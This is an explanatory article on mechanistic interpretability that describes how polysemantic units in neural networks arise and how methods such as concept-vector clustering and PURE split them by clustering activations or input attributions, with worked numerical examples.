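# Splitting a neural network unit into single-concept units by clustering its inputs

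## Why one unit responds to several things, and what its inputs reveal

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from the previous layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes between input and output. They often start with individual numbers in these lists, hoping that each represents one thing in the input, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a passage of French. Some do, but others rise for unrelated things, such as digital clocks and cauliflowers, so no single meaning describes them.

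Since 2023, a small line of research has tried to split units that respond to several things, mostly by looking at what activates them. If one set of earlier units raises a unit's activation on clock images and a different set raises it on cauliflower images, researchers can group the images by which earlier units were responsible and make a new unit for each group.

### Units, channels and pre-activations

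The simplest kind of unit is a neuron, one number in a layer. To compute it, the network multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get the neuron's pre-activation. The network then applies a nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe the image classifier InceptionV1 in these terms and read its weights directly, taking a positive weight to mean that the earlier neuron excites the later one and a negative weight to mean that it inhibits it.

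Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one weighted sum at every position. The sums from one filter form a map, called a channel. Since the same weights produce the whole map, it makes sense to ask what the channel as a whole responds to, so "unit" here covers both neurons and channels. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" more strictly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models, where it means only a value that comes straight after a nonlinear function.

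### Polysemantic units and their causes

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, and single-concept, or monosemantic, if it responds to only one. The best-known example of a polysemantic unit is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, the neuron isn't detecting a shared property such as sleekness, because it should then also respond to snakes and ferrets, and in experiments of this kind only cats and cars turn up. Olah and colleagues also generated images that maximize the neuron's response, and these contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common theme.

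To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually collect its reference set, the inputs that activate it most strongly. This is a convenient starting point, but it can mislead. In a sample of 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), Gurnee and colleagues found that one neuron in a small language model fires on many unrelated word sequences. But when they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron was close to a single-concept unit.

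Polysemanticity has two usual explanations. The first is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has units, so some units must respond to several. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in very small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. The second explanation is that the concepts don't line up with individual units. A concept may correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's activations,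 which is a particular mixture of units, and this direction need not match the axis of any single unit. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately gives training some tendency to align the two. Without one, that tendency is absent, and a unit can respond to several concepts even in a layer with room for all of them.

The second explanation shows that polysemanticity and superposition are different, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls superposition only a possible cause of some polysemantic units. Chance may be another cause. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that a network's random initial weights can leave some neurons polysemantic even when there are more neurons than features.

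Superposition implies that concepts sharing a unit should rarely appear together, because otherwise they would interfere too much. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* and give the example of a beak and a car mirror. This is useful for splitting a unit because, if they are right, a strongly activating input usually shows just one of the unit's concepts, and whatever drove the unit on that input belongs to that concept.

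### The contribution vector

Write q_i for the activation of the i-th unit in the earlier layer, w_i for the weight that connects it to the unit under study, and b for the bias. With n earlier units, the pre-activation is

z = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + … + w_n q_n + b.

The contribution vector is the list of products (w_1 q_1, w_2 q_2, …, w_n q_n). Its entries add up to z − b, the pre-activation minus the bias. The bias is the same on every input, so it could not help to sort them.

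A photograph of a clock on a beach activates earlier units for sand and water, but if the unit under study has zero weight on those units, their entries in its contribution vector are zero. A list of the earlier activations without the weights would still include those units. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the contribution vector in this form for layers where a single weight connects each earlier unit to each later one. When a filter covers several positions, it has several weights for each earlier channel, and the channel's contribution is the sum of the products over the window.

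Other work uses gradient times activation, a more general quantity that can be computed between any two layers, whatever lies between them. The gradient ∂a/∂q_i is the rate at which the later unit's value a changes when q_i changes slightly, and the attribution to the i-th earlier unit is q_i · ∂a/∂q_i. If a is the pre-activation, the gradient is w_i and the two quantities agree. If a is the value after a nonlinear function f, the gradient is w_i f′(z) (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). For a ReLU, the slope f′(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so the quantities agree on every input that activates the unit, which includes every input in a reference set. With another function directly after the sum, every entry of the vector is multiplied by the same factor f′(z), which changes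 the vector's length but not its direction as long as the factor is positive.

The attributions can differ from the products w_i q_i when the function flattens out. Suppose the unit's value is capped at 5 and some input gives z = 6. A small change in any q_i then leaves the value at 5, so the gradient and every attribution are zero, although the cap doesn't affect the products. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) lists this problem, called saturation, among those that gradient times input doesn't solve. When several layers separate two units, there is no single weight to multiply by, and the gradient sums over all the paths between them.

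Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, also arrive at gradient times activation, but they start from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a unit's value among the earlier units in proportion to what each contributed. Over a single step with no bias, each earlier unit's share of z is again w_i q_i. *PURE* then switches to gradient times activation because it takes little compute. Ancona and colleagues prove that it matches a common form of relevance propagation when all the network's nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

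### A unit with four inputs

For example, a hypothetical unit might have four inputs, with weights (2, 2, 1, −1) and a bias of 0. The first input detects digits, and the second detects florets, the small knobs on a cauliflower's head. The third detects a texture that clock faces and cauliflowers share, and the fourth detects a pattern that inhibits the unit.

| Earlier unit detects | Weight | Clock: activation | Clock: contribution | Cauliflower: activation | Cauliflower: contribution |
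|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Florets | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Shared texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inhibiting pattern | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Pre-activation | | | 6 | | 6 |

Both images activate the unit at 6, so its output alone can't distinguish them. Their contribution vectors, (6, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 6, 1, −1), are quite different, which we can measure with cosine similarity. This is the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here the products add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and each vector has a squared length of 38, so the similarity is 2/38, or about 0.05. The pairing of clocks with cauliflowers comes from a real channel that Hesse and colleagues found in a trained image classifier.

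Cosine similarity ignores how strongly an input drives the unit. A faint clock that gives activations of (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5) has the contribution vector (3, 0, 0.5, −0.5) and activates the unit at only 3, yet its similarity to the first clock is exactly 1. This is usually desirable, and Bağcı and colleagues scale every contribution vector to length one before grouping, so that the groups reflect which earlier units contributed rather than how strongly.

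The last two inputs in the table are shared inputs, which contribute to the unit for both of its concepts. They do little harm while they are small. But if the texture detector's activation rises from 1 to 6 on both images, the vectors become (6, 0, 6, −1) and (0, 6, 6, −1), with a similarity of about 0.51. The two groups now lie much closer together, even though nothing about the digits or the florets has changed.

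An image in which a digit and a floret fall under the same filter would cause a different problem. Its contribution vector would be (6, 6, 1, −1), and it would activate the unit at 12, putting it at the top of the reference set. But it would be equally similar to the clock and the cauliflower, at about 0.72, so it would belong to neither group. The method depends on such images being rare, as they should be if the unit responds to both concepts because of superposition.

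### The pathway assumption

The central assumption behind sorting inputs this way is that different concepts reach a unit through different pathways from earlier layers. Dreyer and colleagues state it in terms of circuits, where a circuit is the set of units and connections in a network that does one particular job. They assume that each single concept has its own circuit, and suggest that a unit becomes polysemantic because several circuits run through it. A circuit in principle reaches back to the input, but Dreyer and colleagues, Hesse and colleagues, and Bağcı and colleagues all look at only one earlier layer and use that part of the circuit to stand in for the rest.

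The assumption can fail at this shortcut because the earlier units may be polysemantic too. Suppose the first input in the example responded to both digits and florets, and the second to something absent from both images, such as wheels. The clock and the cauliflower would then both give activations of (3, 0, 1, 1) and contributions of (6, 0, 1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 1. The unit would still activate at 6 on both images and be as polysemantic as before, but no method that groups contribution vectors could find the two concepts, because they were already mixed in the previous layer and produce identical vectors. Olah and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of weights: if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, which can't be considered separately. In the changed example, a single weight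 of 2 connects digits to the clock response and florets to the cauliflower response.

One could trace back another layer to find what drove the mixed input on each image. Dreyer and colleagues mention grouping by full circuits as future work. Tracing further back may help, though the earlier layer could be just as mixed.

Most real cases presumably lie somewhere between the two versions of the example. If the first input responds to digits at 3 and to florets at 2, and the second responds only to florets, at 1, then the clock's contributions are still (6, 0, 1, −1), the cauliflower's are (4, 2, 1, −1), and their similarity is about 0.90. A grouping method has to be sensitive enough to detect the remaining difference without also splitting clocks apart over their ordinary variation.

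However, the assumption can hold even if the earlier units each respond to several things, as long as the overall patterns differ. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a language model that all fire on the phrase "social security" and also on many other things. Because their other triggers don't overlap, the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. A later unit that takes its input from all three could still show a recognisable contribution pattern for "social security". The same study found signs that superposition is heaviest in roughly the first quarter of the layers it examined, so the assumption seems less likely to hold near the input than in later layers, at least in language models.

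### Polysemantic and faceted units

The assumption that different concepts come with different pathways does not imply the converse, that different pathways mean different concepts, which would also be useful. Hesse and colleagues assume something close to the converse, that similar concepts produce similar activity in the preceding layer. This is doubtful for faceted neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues define as neurons that respond to several different things with a shared meaning. Their example is a cutlery neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons. A polysemantic neuron responds to things without a shared meaning, such as dice and poetry. Grouping the inputs that activate a neuron can yield several clusters for either kind.

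The four-input unit would give the same numbers if its first input detected the tines of a fork and its second the bowl of a spoon. A fork would give (6, 0, 1, −1) and a spoon (0, 6, 1, −1), so their similarity would be 0.05, the same as for the clock and the cauliflower. A real cutlery unit would probably also draw on detectors for handles and polished metal, and these shared inputs would raise the similarity. So we might expect faceted units to show less separation on average, but no particular similarity value distinguishes them from units that respond to unrelated things.

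Gurnee and colleagues concede that the distinction is subjective for now, because nobody has defined what a shared meaning is. The definition of a feature that Elhage and colleagues favour makes this harder in a way, because it includes any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. By that standard forks might well be a feature, and splitting the cutlery unit into forks and spoons would be a refinement rather than a mistake. Gurnee and colleagues give a similar example from text, in which a small language model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouting. How finely to split a unit therefore depends on what the split is for.

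### Virtual and explicit splits

Once the inputs are grouped, the groups can be used in two ways. The first, a virtual split, only sorts inputs. Dreyer and colleagues treat the centre of each group as a "virtual" neuron, and for a new image they compute the attributions and find the nearest centre. The network is unchanged, so the split can't damage its behaviour, but it also adds no new units to run. This method can identify that an image activated the unit through the clock group, but it provides no way to turn down the clock response while leaving the cauliflower response alone.

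An explicit split changes the network's weights by replacing the original unit with several subunits, ideally one for each concept, each with its own incoming weights and activation. Hesse and colleagues chose this route partly because it lets them generate an image that maximises a single subunit, which is difficult or impossible with a virtual subunit. New weights can change what the rest of the network receives, so explicit methods of this family aim for exact recovery, meaning that the recombined subunits give the original unit's value on every input. Digit and floret inputs are easy to assign to separate subunits, but shared inputs are harder. When no group clearly claims an input, Bağcı and colleagues divide its weight equally among the subunits.

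The main alternative to splitting single units is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent all of a layer's activations using a few active features from a much larger set. These features are often easier to interpret than the original units, but they reconstruct the layer only approximately, so replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction means the network no longer behaves exactly as it did.

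## The first attempts: grouping images by the whole layer's activations

Before anyone grouped contribution vectors, researchers grouped images by the activations of a whole layer. An image's activation vector lists the activation of every unit in the layer. Running the image through the network already produces this vector, so obtaining it takes little extra computation. But the vector isn't specific to any one unit. If two units in the same layer both respond strongly to an image, they share one activation vector for it, whereas their contribution vectors normally differ.

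### One picture for each group

Clustering a unit's inputs began as a way to make clearer pictures of what the unit responds to. Activation maximization makes such a picture by starting from a random image and repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the unit's activation. If the unit responds to several kinds of image, the result tends to be a jumble, because different parts of the picture come to resemble different kinds. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) studied this in the output units of an image classifier, each of which stands for a class such as "orange" or "pool table". They clustered the images of a class by their activations in the last hidden layer, then generated a separate picture for each cluster using only the hidden units active in that cluster.

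In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made this more systematic. They used a variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, with 4,096 units in its last hidden layer and 1,000 output units, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection. For each output unit, they recorded the last hidden layer's activations on the roughly 1,300 training images of its class. They compressed each image's 4,096 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar items close together on a flat map. They grouped the points on this map with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k, by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving the centres until the assignments stop changing. They set k to 10, averaged the 15 images nearest to each centre and started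 activation maximization from each blurry average.

The bell pepper unit then gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and the grocery store unit gave a shopfront as well as rows of produce. For these output units, Nguyen and colleagues clustered images by the activations of the layer directly below. Multiplying each activation by its weight into the output unit would have given the contribution vector. For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 most strongly activating images by the activations of the unit's own layer rather than the layer below.

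Some of the hidden units gave strange results. One of them, two layers before the output, responded to turtles and scuba divers, but also to bells, human faces and trucks. Activation maximization led to much the same picture, something like a turtle with goggles, whichever group's average Nguyen and colleagues started from. They couldn't tell whether the unit mixed several concepts or responded to something the images had in common, perhaps a circular outline. They also tried layer-wise relevance propagation, tracing the activation all the way back to the pixels, but found the heat maps hard to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues later derived their method from the same technique. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* cites these hidden units as the earliest mention of polysemanticity it could find in the machine learning literature.

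### From clusters to concept vectors

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, made splitting the neuron their main aim. For a given neuron, their method produces a set of concept vectors, which are directions in the layer's activation space, ideally one per concept. They tested it on the image classifier Inception V3, mostly in Mixed 7b, a layer near the end whose 2,048 channels they call neurons. To save computation, they used only 130 random images from each ImageNet class.

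The method first averages each channel's map over all positions, so that 2,048 numbers describe each image. For a chosen neuron, the reference set is the 100 images that activate it most. A wide background can influence the averaged vector more than a small object does, because it fills more positions.

Next, they compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of the 100 vectors and apply agglomerative clustering. Every image begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold. To choose which two to merge, they use Ward's criterion, which picks the pair whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B images and mean vectors m_A and m_B, the added spread is

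n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖².

The threshold therefore determines the number of clusters, whereas Nguyen and colleagues fixed that number in advance. Researchers still have to choose the threshold, and because the formula depends on how many images the clusters contain, a threshold that works for 100 images may not suit 1,000. O'Mahony and colleagues used a threshold of 15 for Mixed 7b and say that each layer needs its own range.

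They then run k-means on the same images with the number of clusters just found, because its centres make it easy to discard images that lie far from the rest of their cluster. They also drop any cluster with fewer than five images. Finally, they average the activation vectors left in each cluster and scale the average, m, to length one, which gives the concept vector v = m/‖m‖.

### What the clusters contained

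Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images showed a net-like pattern. At a threshold of 15, the algorithm found three clusters but discarded the nets because their cluster was below the minimum size. This left one concept vector for apples and one for sports. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after the small clusters were removed, so the clean separation that O'Mahony and colleagues show for this neuron applies to about half of its reference set. The rule against small clusters can remove a real but rare concept along with the noise.

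The images for neuron 5 split into peacocks and vans, and those for neuron 27 into toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Other neurons gave a single cluster. For example, neuron 16 responded to elliptical shapes and neuron 13 to dark backgrounds. However, most of the neurons examined in this layer seemed polysemantic to some degree.

Neuron 1 is more like the cutlery unit of the previous section. It responded to underwater scenes, and at a threshold of 15 the method separated scuba divers from general scenes such as coral. These two clusters merged above about 17, whereas neuron 35's apple and sports clusters stayed apart until about 28. We would expect this if related concepts lie closer together in activation space. But at the threshold O'Mahony and colleagues used, the method split both neurons in two, and two examples are too few to suggest a better threshold.

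### How convincing the evaluation is

O'Mahony and colleagues checked whether the concept vectors were easier to interpret than the original neuron. For each vector v, they looked at the images with the largest projections onto it, where the projection is the dot product of the image's activation vector and v. For neuron 35, the top images for one vector showed apples and those for the other showed sports. The researchers also generated images to maximize each projection. The apple vector produced round shapes with the hollow around a stem, and the sports vector produced large green squares like playing fields. Images generated for the neuron itself showed nothing they could recognise.

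Eight people, three of them experts in the field, also took part in a small test, which used concepts from the first eight neurons to avoid picking favourable cases. In four questions, participants had to find the image that didn't belong among images that projected strongly onto one concept vector, and all of them found it every time. In another four, they judged whether a given label suited a set of images, and said it did 97% of the time. The only objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

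Their numerical evidence is weaker. They report that images in a cluster have much higher projections onto the cluster's concept vector than onto the neuron's own direction. But the cluster's average projection onto any unit vector u is the dot product of u and the cluster's mean m, which is largest when u points the same way as m. The concept vector points that way by construction, so the average projection onto it is at least as high as onto the neuron's direction, even if the cluster is a random handful of images. They also found larger distances between clusters than within them, but the clustering algorithm is designed to produce groups with this property.

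The human test doesn't have this problem, but it suggests only that images with large projections onto a concept vector look alike to people, not that the vector accounts for part of what the neuron does. If a layer's activations already place similar images close together, groups of similar-looking images might appear whichever neuron one started from.

### Clusters without a starting neuron

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives some reason to think that they do. Its experiments group samples of activation vectors from InceptionV1, an image network, and GPT-2 small, a language model, without starting from a neuron. They use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves scattered points out. Each point is the vector at one position in an image for InceptionV1, or at one token for GPT-2 small.

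Most of the resulting clusters were single-concept in both networks. InceptionV1 had some clusters for specific kinds of animal, and GPT-2 small had clusters for strings of DNA letters and for particular emotional states. But individual units in InceptionV1 can be polysemantic, including one that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The proposed explanation is that a network computes a roughly smooth function, so it processes nearby activation vectors similarly, and vectors processed similarly probably represent similar things. A single unit's direction can extend into several regions of activation space with different meanings.

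This evidence comes from looking at examples from the clusters. It doesn't include a count of how many clusters were single-concept or a test with outside judges. Some directions were also largely single-concept, namely those from non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activation vectors as sums of a limited set of non-negative patterns.

If a single meaning belongs to a region, then replacing a cluster with a concept vector loses the region's boundaries, because a direction extends indefinitely. Images far from the cluster can still have large projections onto the vector, so O'Mahony and colleagues were right to check the images that projected most strongly, and not only those in the original cluster.

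Clustering also puts each vector in only one group. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* compares this to a description in which only one feature can be active at a time. The restriction matters less when each position in an image has its own vector, because a clock and the sand beside it can go to different clusters. But O'Mahony and colleagues average over positions, so each image has only one vector, and a photograph of a clock on a beach has to be grouped with either the clocks or the beaches.

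### A direction instead of a part of the neuron

The four-input unit from the previous section illustrates what happens to such a photograph. Suppose its layer also contains units that detect clock hands, sand and kitchen worktops, and that the network processes three photographs.

| Unit in the same layer | Clock on a beach | Clock in a kitchen | Cauliflower in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-input unit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
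| Clock hands | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sand | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Worktop | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The Euclidean distance between the two clocks is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3, while the distance between the two kitchen photographs is only 3, so agglomerative clustering would merge the kitchen clock with the cauliflower first. The four-input unit's own activation doesn't affect these distances, because it is 6 for every image. Clustering the unit's contribution vectors would instead merge the two clocks first, because the unit has zero weight on sand and worktops, which makes the clocks' vectors identical.

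Real layers have many more units, and a reference set shows its objects in many settings, so the background won't always dominate. It can even help if clocks mostly hang on walls and cauliflowers mostly lie in kitchens, although the groups would then be correct because of the settings, not the objects. Whole-layer activations also have the advantage of including the clock-hands unit, which might still distinguish clocks from cauliflowers when the earlier layer has already mixed digits with florets.

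Even when the clustering works, the resulting concept vector mixes all the units in the layer, so it isn't a part of the original unit. Suppose the two clocks did end up in one cluster. Their average is (6, 3, 4, 4), and scaling it to length one gives about (0.68, 0.34, 0.46, 0.46). An empty beach with activations of (0, 0, 8, 0) has a projection of about 3.6 onto this clock vector, although the four-input unit doesn't respond to it. More clocks in more varied places would shrink the sand and worktop entries, but only if the algorithm grouped those clocks together.

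The concept vectors don't add up to the unit either. The cauliflower photograph alone would give the vector (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). The kitchen clock then has a projection of about 8.8 onto the clock vector and 10 onto the cauliflower vector, and the method doesn't relate these two numbers to the unit's activation of 6. The method also gives no new incoming weights for running the clock part of the unit separately. One could push the layer's activations along the clock vector, but this would change the other three units too.

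For reasons like these, Bağcı and colleagues classify the method as a virtual split. They add that feature visualization can't be applied directly to virtual splits. That claim seems too strong here, since O'Mahony and colleagues did generate images for their concept vectors.

Later methods kept the reference set and the clustering, but replaced the layer's activations with how much each of the neuron's inputs contributed to its activation. Dreyer and colleagues objected that a layer's activations depend on every feature in an image, and measured better separation with attributions to the earlier layer. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) makes a similar change for language models, multiplying a neuron's input by its weights before clustering.

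## PURE: sorting a neuron's images by what drove them

In April 2024, Dreyer and colleagues introduced PURE (short for "Purifying Representations"), which, like O'Mahony and colleagues' method, clusters the images that most activate a neuron. PURE describes each image by how much each unit in the layer below contributed to that neuron's activation, rather than by the activations of the whole layer.

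Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on convolutional image classifiers, where each "neuron" is a channel. A neuron's reference set is the 100 images on which its map reaches the highest value at any position, so an image can be included because of one small detail. For each image, PURE computes the attribution q_i · ∂a/∂q_i for every unit i in the layer below. K-means then divides the 100 attribution vectors into k groups, with k chosen in advance and usually set to 2. The centre of each group serves as a virtual neuron, and PURE assigns a new image to the nearest centre. PURE needs no labels or further training.

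### The four-input unit

Suppose the reference set of the four-input unit contains four photographs. The unit is active on all of them, so the gradient for each input equals that input's weight, and its attribution equals its contribution.

| Photograph | Attribution vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear clock | (6, 0, 1, −1) | 6 |
| Faint clock | (3, 0, 0.5, −0.5) | 3 |
| Large cauliflower | (0, 6, 1, −1) | 6 |
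| Small cauliflower | (0, 4, 1, −1) | 4 |

Suppose k-means makes an unlucky start, with its two centres on the two clocks. Both cauliflowers are nearer to the faint clock (at distances of 6.7 and 5.0) than to the clear one (8.5 and 7.2), so k-means puts them in the faint clock's group. That group's centre moves to the average of its three members, about (1, 3.3, 0.8, −0.8). The faint clock is now 3.9 from its own centre but only 3.1 from the clear clock, so k-means moves it to the clear clock's group. The centres become (4.5, 0, 0.75, −0.75) for the clocks and (0, 5, 1, −1) for the cauliflowers, and further steps change nothing.

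A new clock image with more of the shared texture might have the vector (5, 0, 2, −1). It lies 1.4 from the clock centre and 7.1 from the cauliflower centre, so PURE assigns it to the clocks. The virtual clock neuron counts as active when the original neuron is active and the image's vector is closer to the clock centre than to the cauliflower centre.

Dreyer and colleagues don't mention scaling the vectors to length one. Without that step, k-means treats the faint clock and the clear clock as different, but this probably matters little in PURE because all 100 images activate the neuron strongly.

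### Tracing an activation backwards

Dreyer and colleagues derive the attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a neuron's activation and distributes it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, and so on. The amount that a neuron has to pass on is its relevance. If neuron j has relevance R_j and pre-activation z_j, and neuron i below it adds z_ij to that pre-activation, then i receives

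R_ij = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls these amounts relevance messages. A lower neuron usually feeds several upper ones, and its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from them. Under the guiding principle described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the layer below.

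For the clear clock, the first step returns the four-input unit's contributions, so the digit detector receives 6. Suppose that, one layer further back, vertical strokes contributed 2 and horizontal strokes 1 to the digit detector's activation of 3. The detector's relevance of 6 splits in the same ratio, so vertical strokes receive 4 and horizontal strokes 2. If the texture detector also takes input from vertical strokes, the relevance it passes back to them adds to the 4.

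Dreyer and colleagues call the neurons the nodes of a circuit and the messages its edges, but for simplicity they stop after the first step, one layer back. Because they are explaining only one neuron, each unit in the layer below receives a single message, so they don't need to sum over different routes. Going back one layer also takes little computation, although slightly more than clustering activations.

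Staying close to the neuron may have another advantage. Relevance traced back to the pixels would depend on where each clock was in its photograph, so two clocks in opposite corners would share no relevant pixels. The units one layer back are more likely to stand for recognisable parts such as digits. The drawback, as described in the first section, is that this layer may already have mixed the concepts.

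Switching from relevance propagation to gradient times activation makes no difference in the ReLU networks that Dreyer and colleagues tested. Ancona and colleagues show that the two calculations differ only in how they go back through a nonlinear function: the gradient multiplies by the function's slope, whereas relevance propagation multiplies by the ratio of the function's output to its input. For the first section's capped unit, with a pre-activation of 6 and a value of 5, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 5/6, so relevance propagation would still distribute a total of 5 among the inputs.

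### Measuring how well the images separate

The experiments use the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, three image classifiers of increasing depth trained on ImageNet. This layer has 512 channels in ResNet-34 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

No dataset records which concept drove a neuron on each image, so Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to compare the images. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images that look alike tend to have embeddings close together. They first crop each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, because otherwise the embedding would mostly describe the rest of the photograph. To find that part, they propagate relevance from the highest point of the neuron's map back to the pixels, smooth the result and keep the area where it exceeds 1% of its peak.

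For each neuron, they then compute the within-cluster distance, which is the mean Euclidean distance between the embeddings of pairs of crops from the same cluster, and the between-cluster distance, which is the same mean for pairs from different clusters. A good split has a small within-cluster distance and a large between-cluster distance.

To find polysemantic neurons, Dreyer and colleagues first ran k-means with two clusters on the CLIP embeddings themselves and subtracted the within-cluster distance from the between-cluster distance. They estimate that a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons gained markedly from the split. As with O'Mahony and colleagues' distances, any neuron should show some gap between these distances, because k-means formed the clusters from the same embeddings. The gap can therefore rank neurons, but there is no natural threshold above which a neuron counts as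 polysemantic.

PURE found clearly different groups in many of the highly ranked neurons. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard in a hot dog. Other neurons had groups that looked more alike, such as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Neurons for chains and for the seashore ranked near the bottom, and their two clusters only divided similar pictures.

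Dreyer and colleagues also show five randomly chosen ResNet-50 neurons and judge three of them to be polysemantic. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of a few hundred. If 400 of the 2,048 neurons were polysemantic, a random draw of five would include three or more only about 5% of the time. The small sample could explain this, but more likely the estimate includes only neurons with a large gap, while someone looking at the pictures would also notice milder mixtures. O'Mahony and colleagues, who judged by looking, thought most of the neurons they examined in Inception V3 were polysemantic to some degree.

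The gaps appear to be smaller in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101, which might mean that ResNet-34's neurons are less polysemantic. If superposition depended only on the number of channels, we would expect the opposite, since ResNet-34 has far fewer channels for the same 1,000 classes. But ResNet-101 is deeper and may represent more concepts. Dreyer and colleagues leave the comparison between architectures to future work.

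### Contributions against activations

The main experiment compares three ways of grouping each neuron's 100 images, all using k-means. PURE clusters the attribution vectors. The second method clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer, as O'Mahony and colleagues did. The third clusters embeddings of the crops from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Dreyer and colleagues regard this as an ideal visual separation, though one that takes a lot of computation because it requires making all the crops and running a second large network. The distances are computed with CLIP.

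In ResNet-101 with two clusters, PURE's clusters were tighter and farther apart than those from activation clustering, and came close to DINOv2's. PURE also separated the images better than activations did in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and for each number of clusters from two to five. This is better evidence than the gap used to find polysemantic neurons, because neither PURE nor the activation method used the CLIP embeddings to form its clusters.

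The within-cluster distances generally fell as k rose. Smaller groups tend to be more uniform whatever the neuron responds to, so this alone doesn't show that the additional virtual neurons correspond to real concepts. The between-cluster distances often fell too. If a neuron responds only to clocks and cauliflowers, a third cluster has to split one of them, say into round and square clocks. Pairs of a round and a square clock then count towards the between-cluster distance and lower it. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most of the neurons are close to single-concept.

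A second experiment compared images directly, without clustering. For pairs of images among a neuron's top 50, Dreyer and colleagues measured the distance between their crops using CLIP, then the distance between the full images using PURE's attributions and using the layer's activations. In all three networks, the CLIP distances correlated more strongly with the attribution distances than with the activation distances across all neurons in the layer.

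For example, neuron 1028, apparently in ResNet-101, responds to vegetation on the horizon, usually a thin strip of a much larger photograph. Some of its top images also contain boats, and others contain aeroplanes. Like the sand and worktops in the previous section, these objects can make the activation vectors far apart even when the strips of vegetation look alike, while the attribution vectors can stay close together.

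Activation clustering also goes wrong when one ImageNet class supplies many of a neuron's top images. In ResNet-50, this happened with neurons whose top images included many custard apples or shoji (Japanese paper screens). Photographs of one class share many features, so their activation vectors formed a tight cluster, and every other image went into the second cluster, whatever it showed. When most of the images came from different classes, as with neuron 1147, all the vectors were far apart and the clusters were noisy.

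PURE reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For two neurons whose top images included many lacewings and many buckeyes, the attribution vectors for images of the same class were so similar that PURE's clusters also disagreed with CLIP's. Some disagreements aren't PURE's mistakes, because CLIP sometimes separates objects that a neuron responds to for the same reason.

### How far the comparison goes

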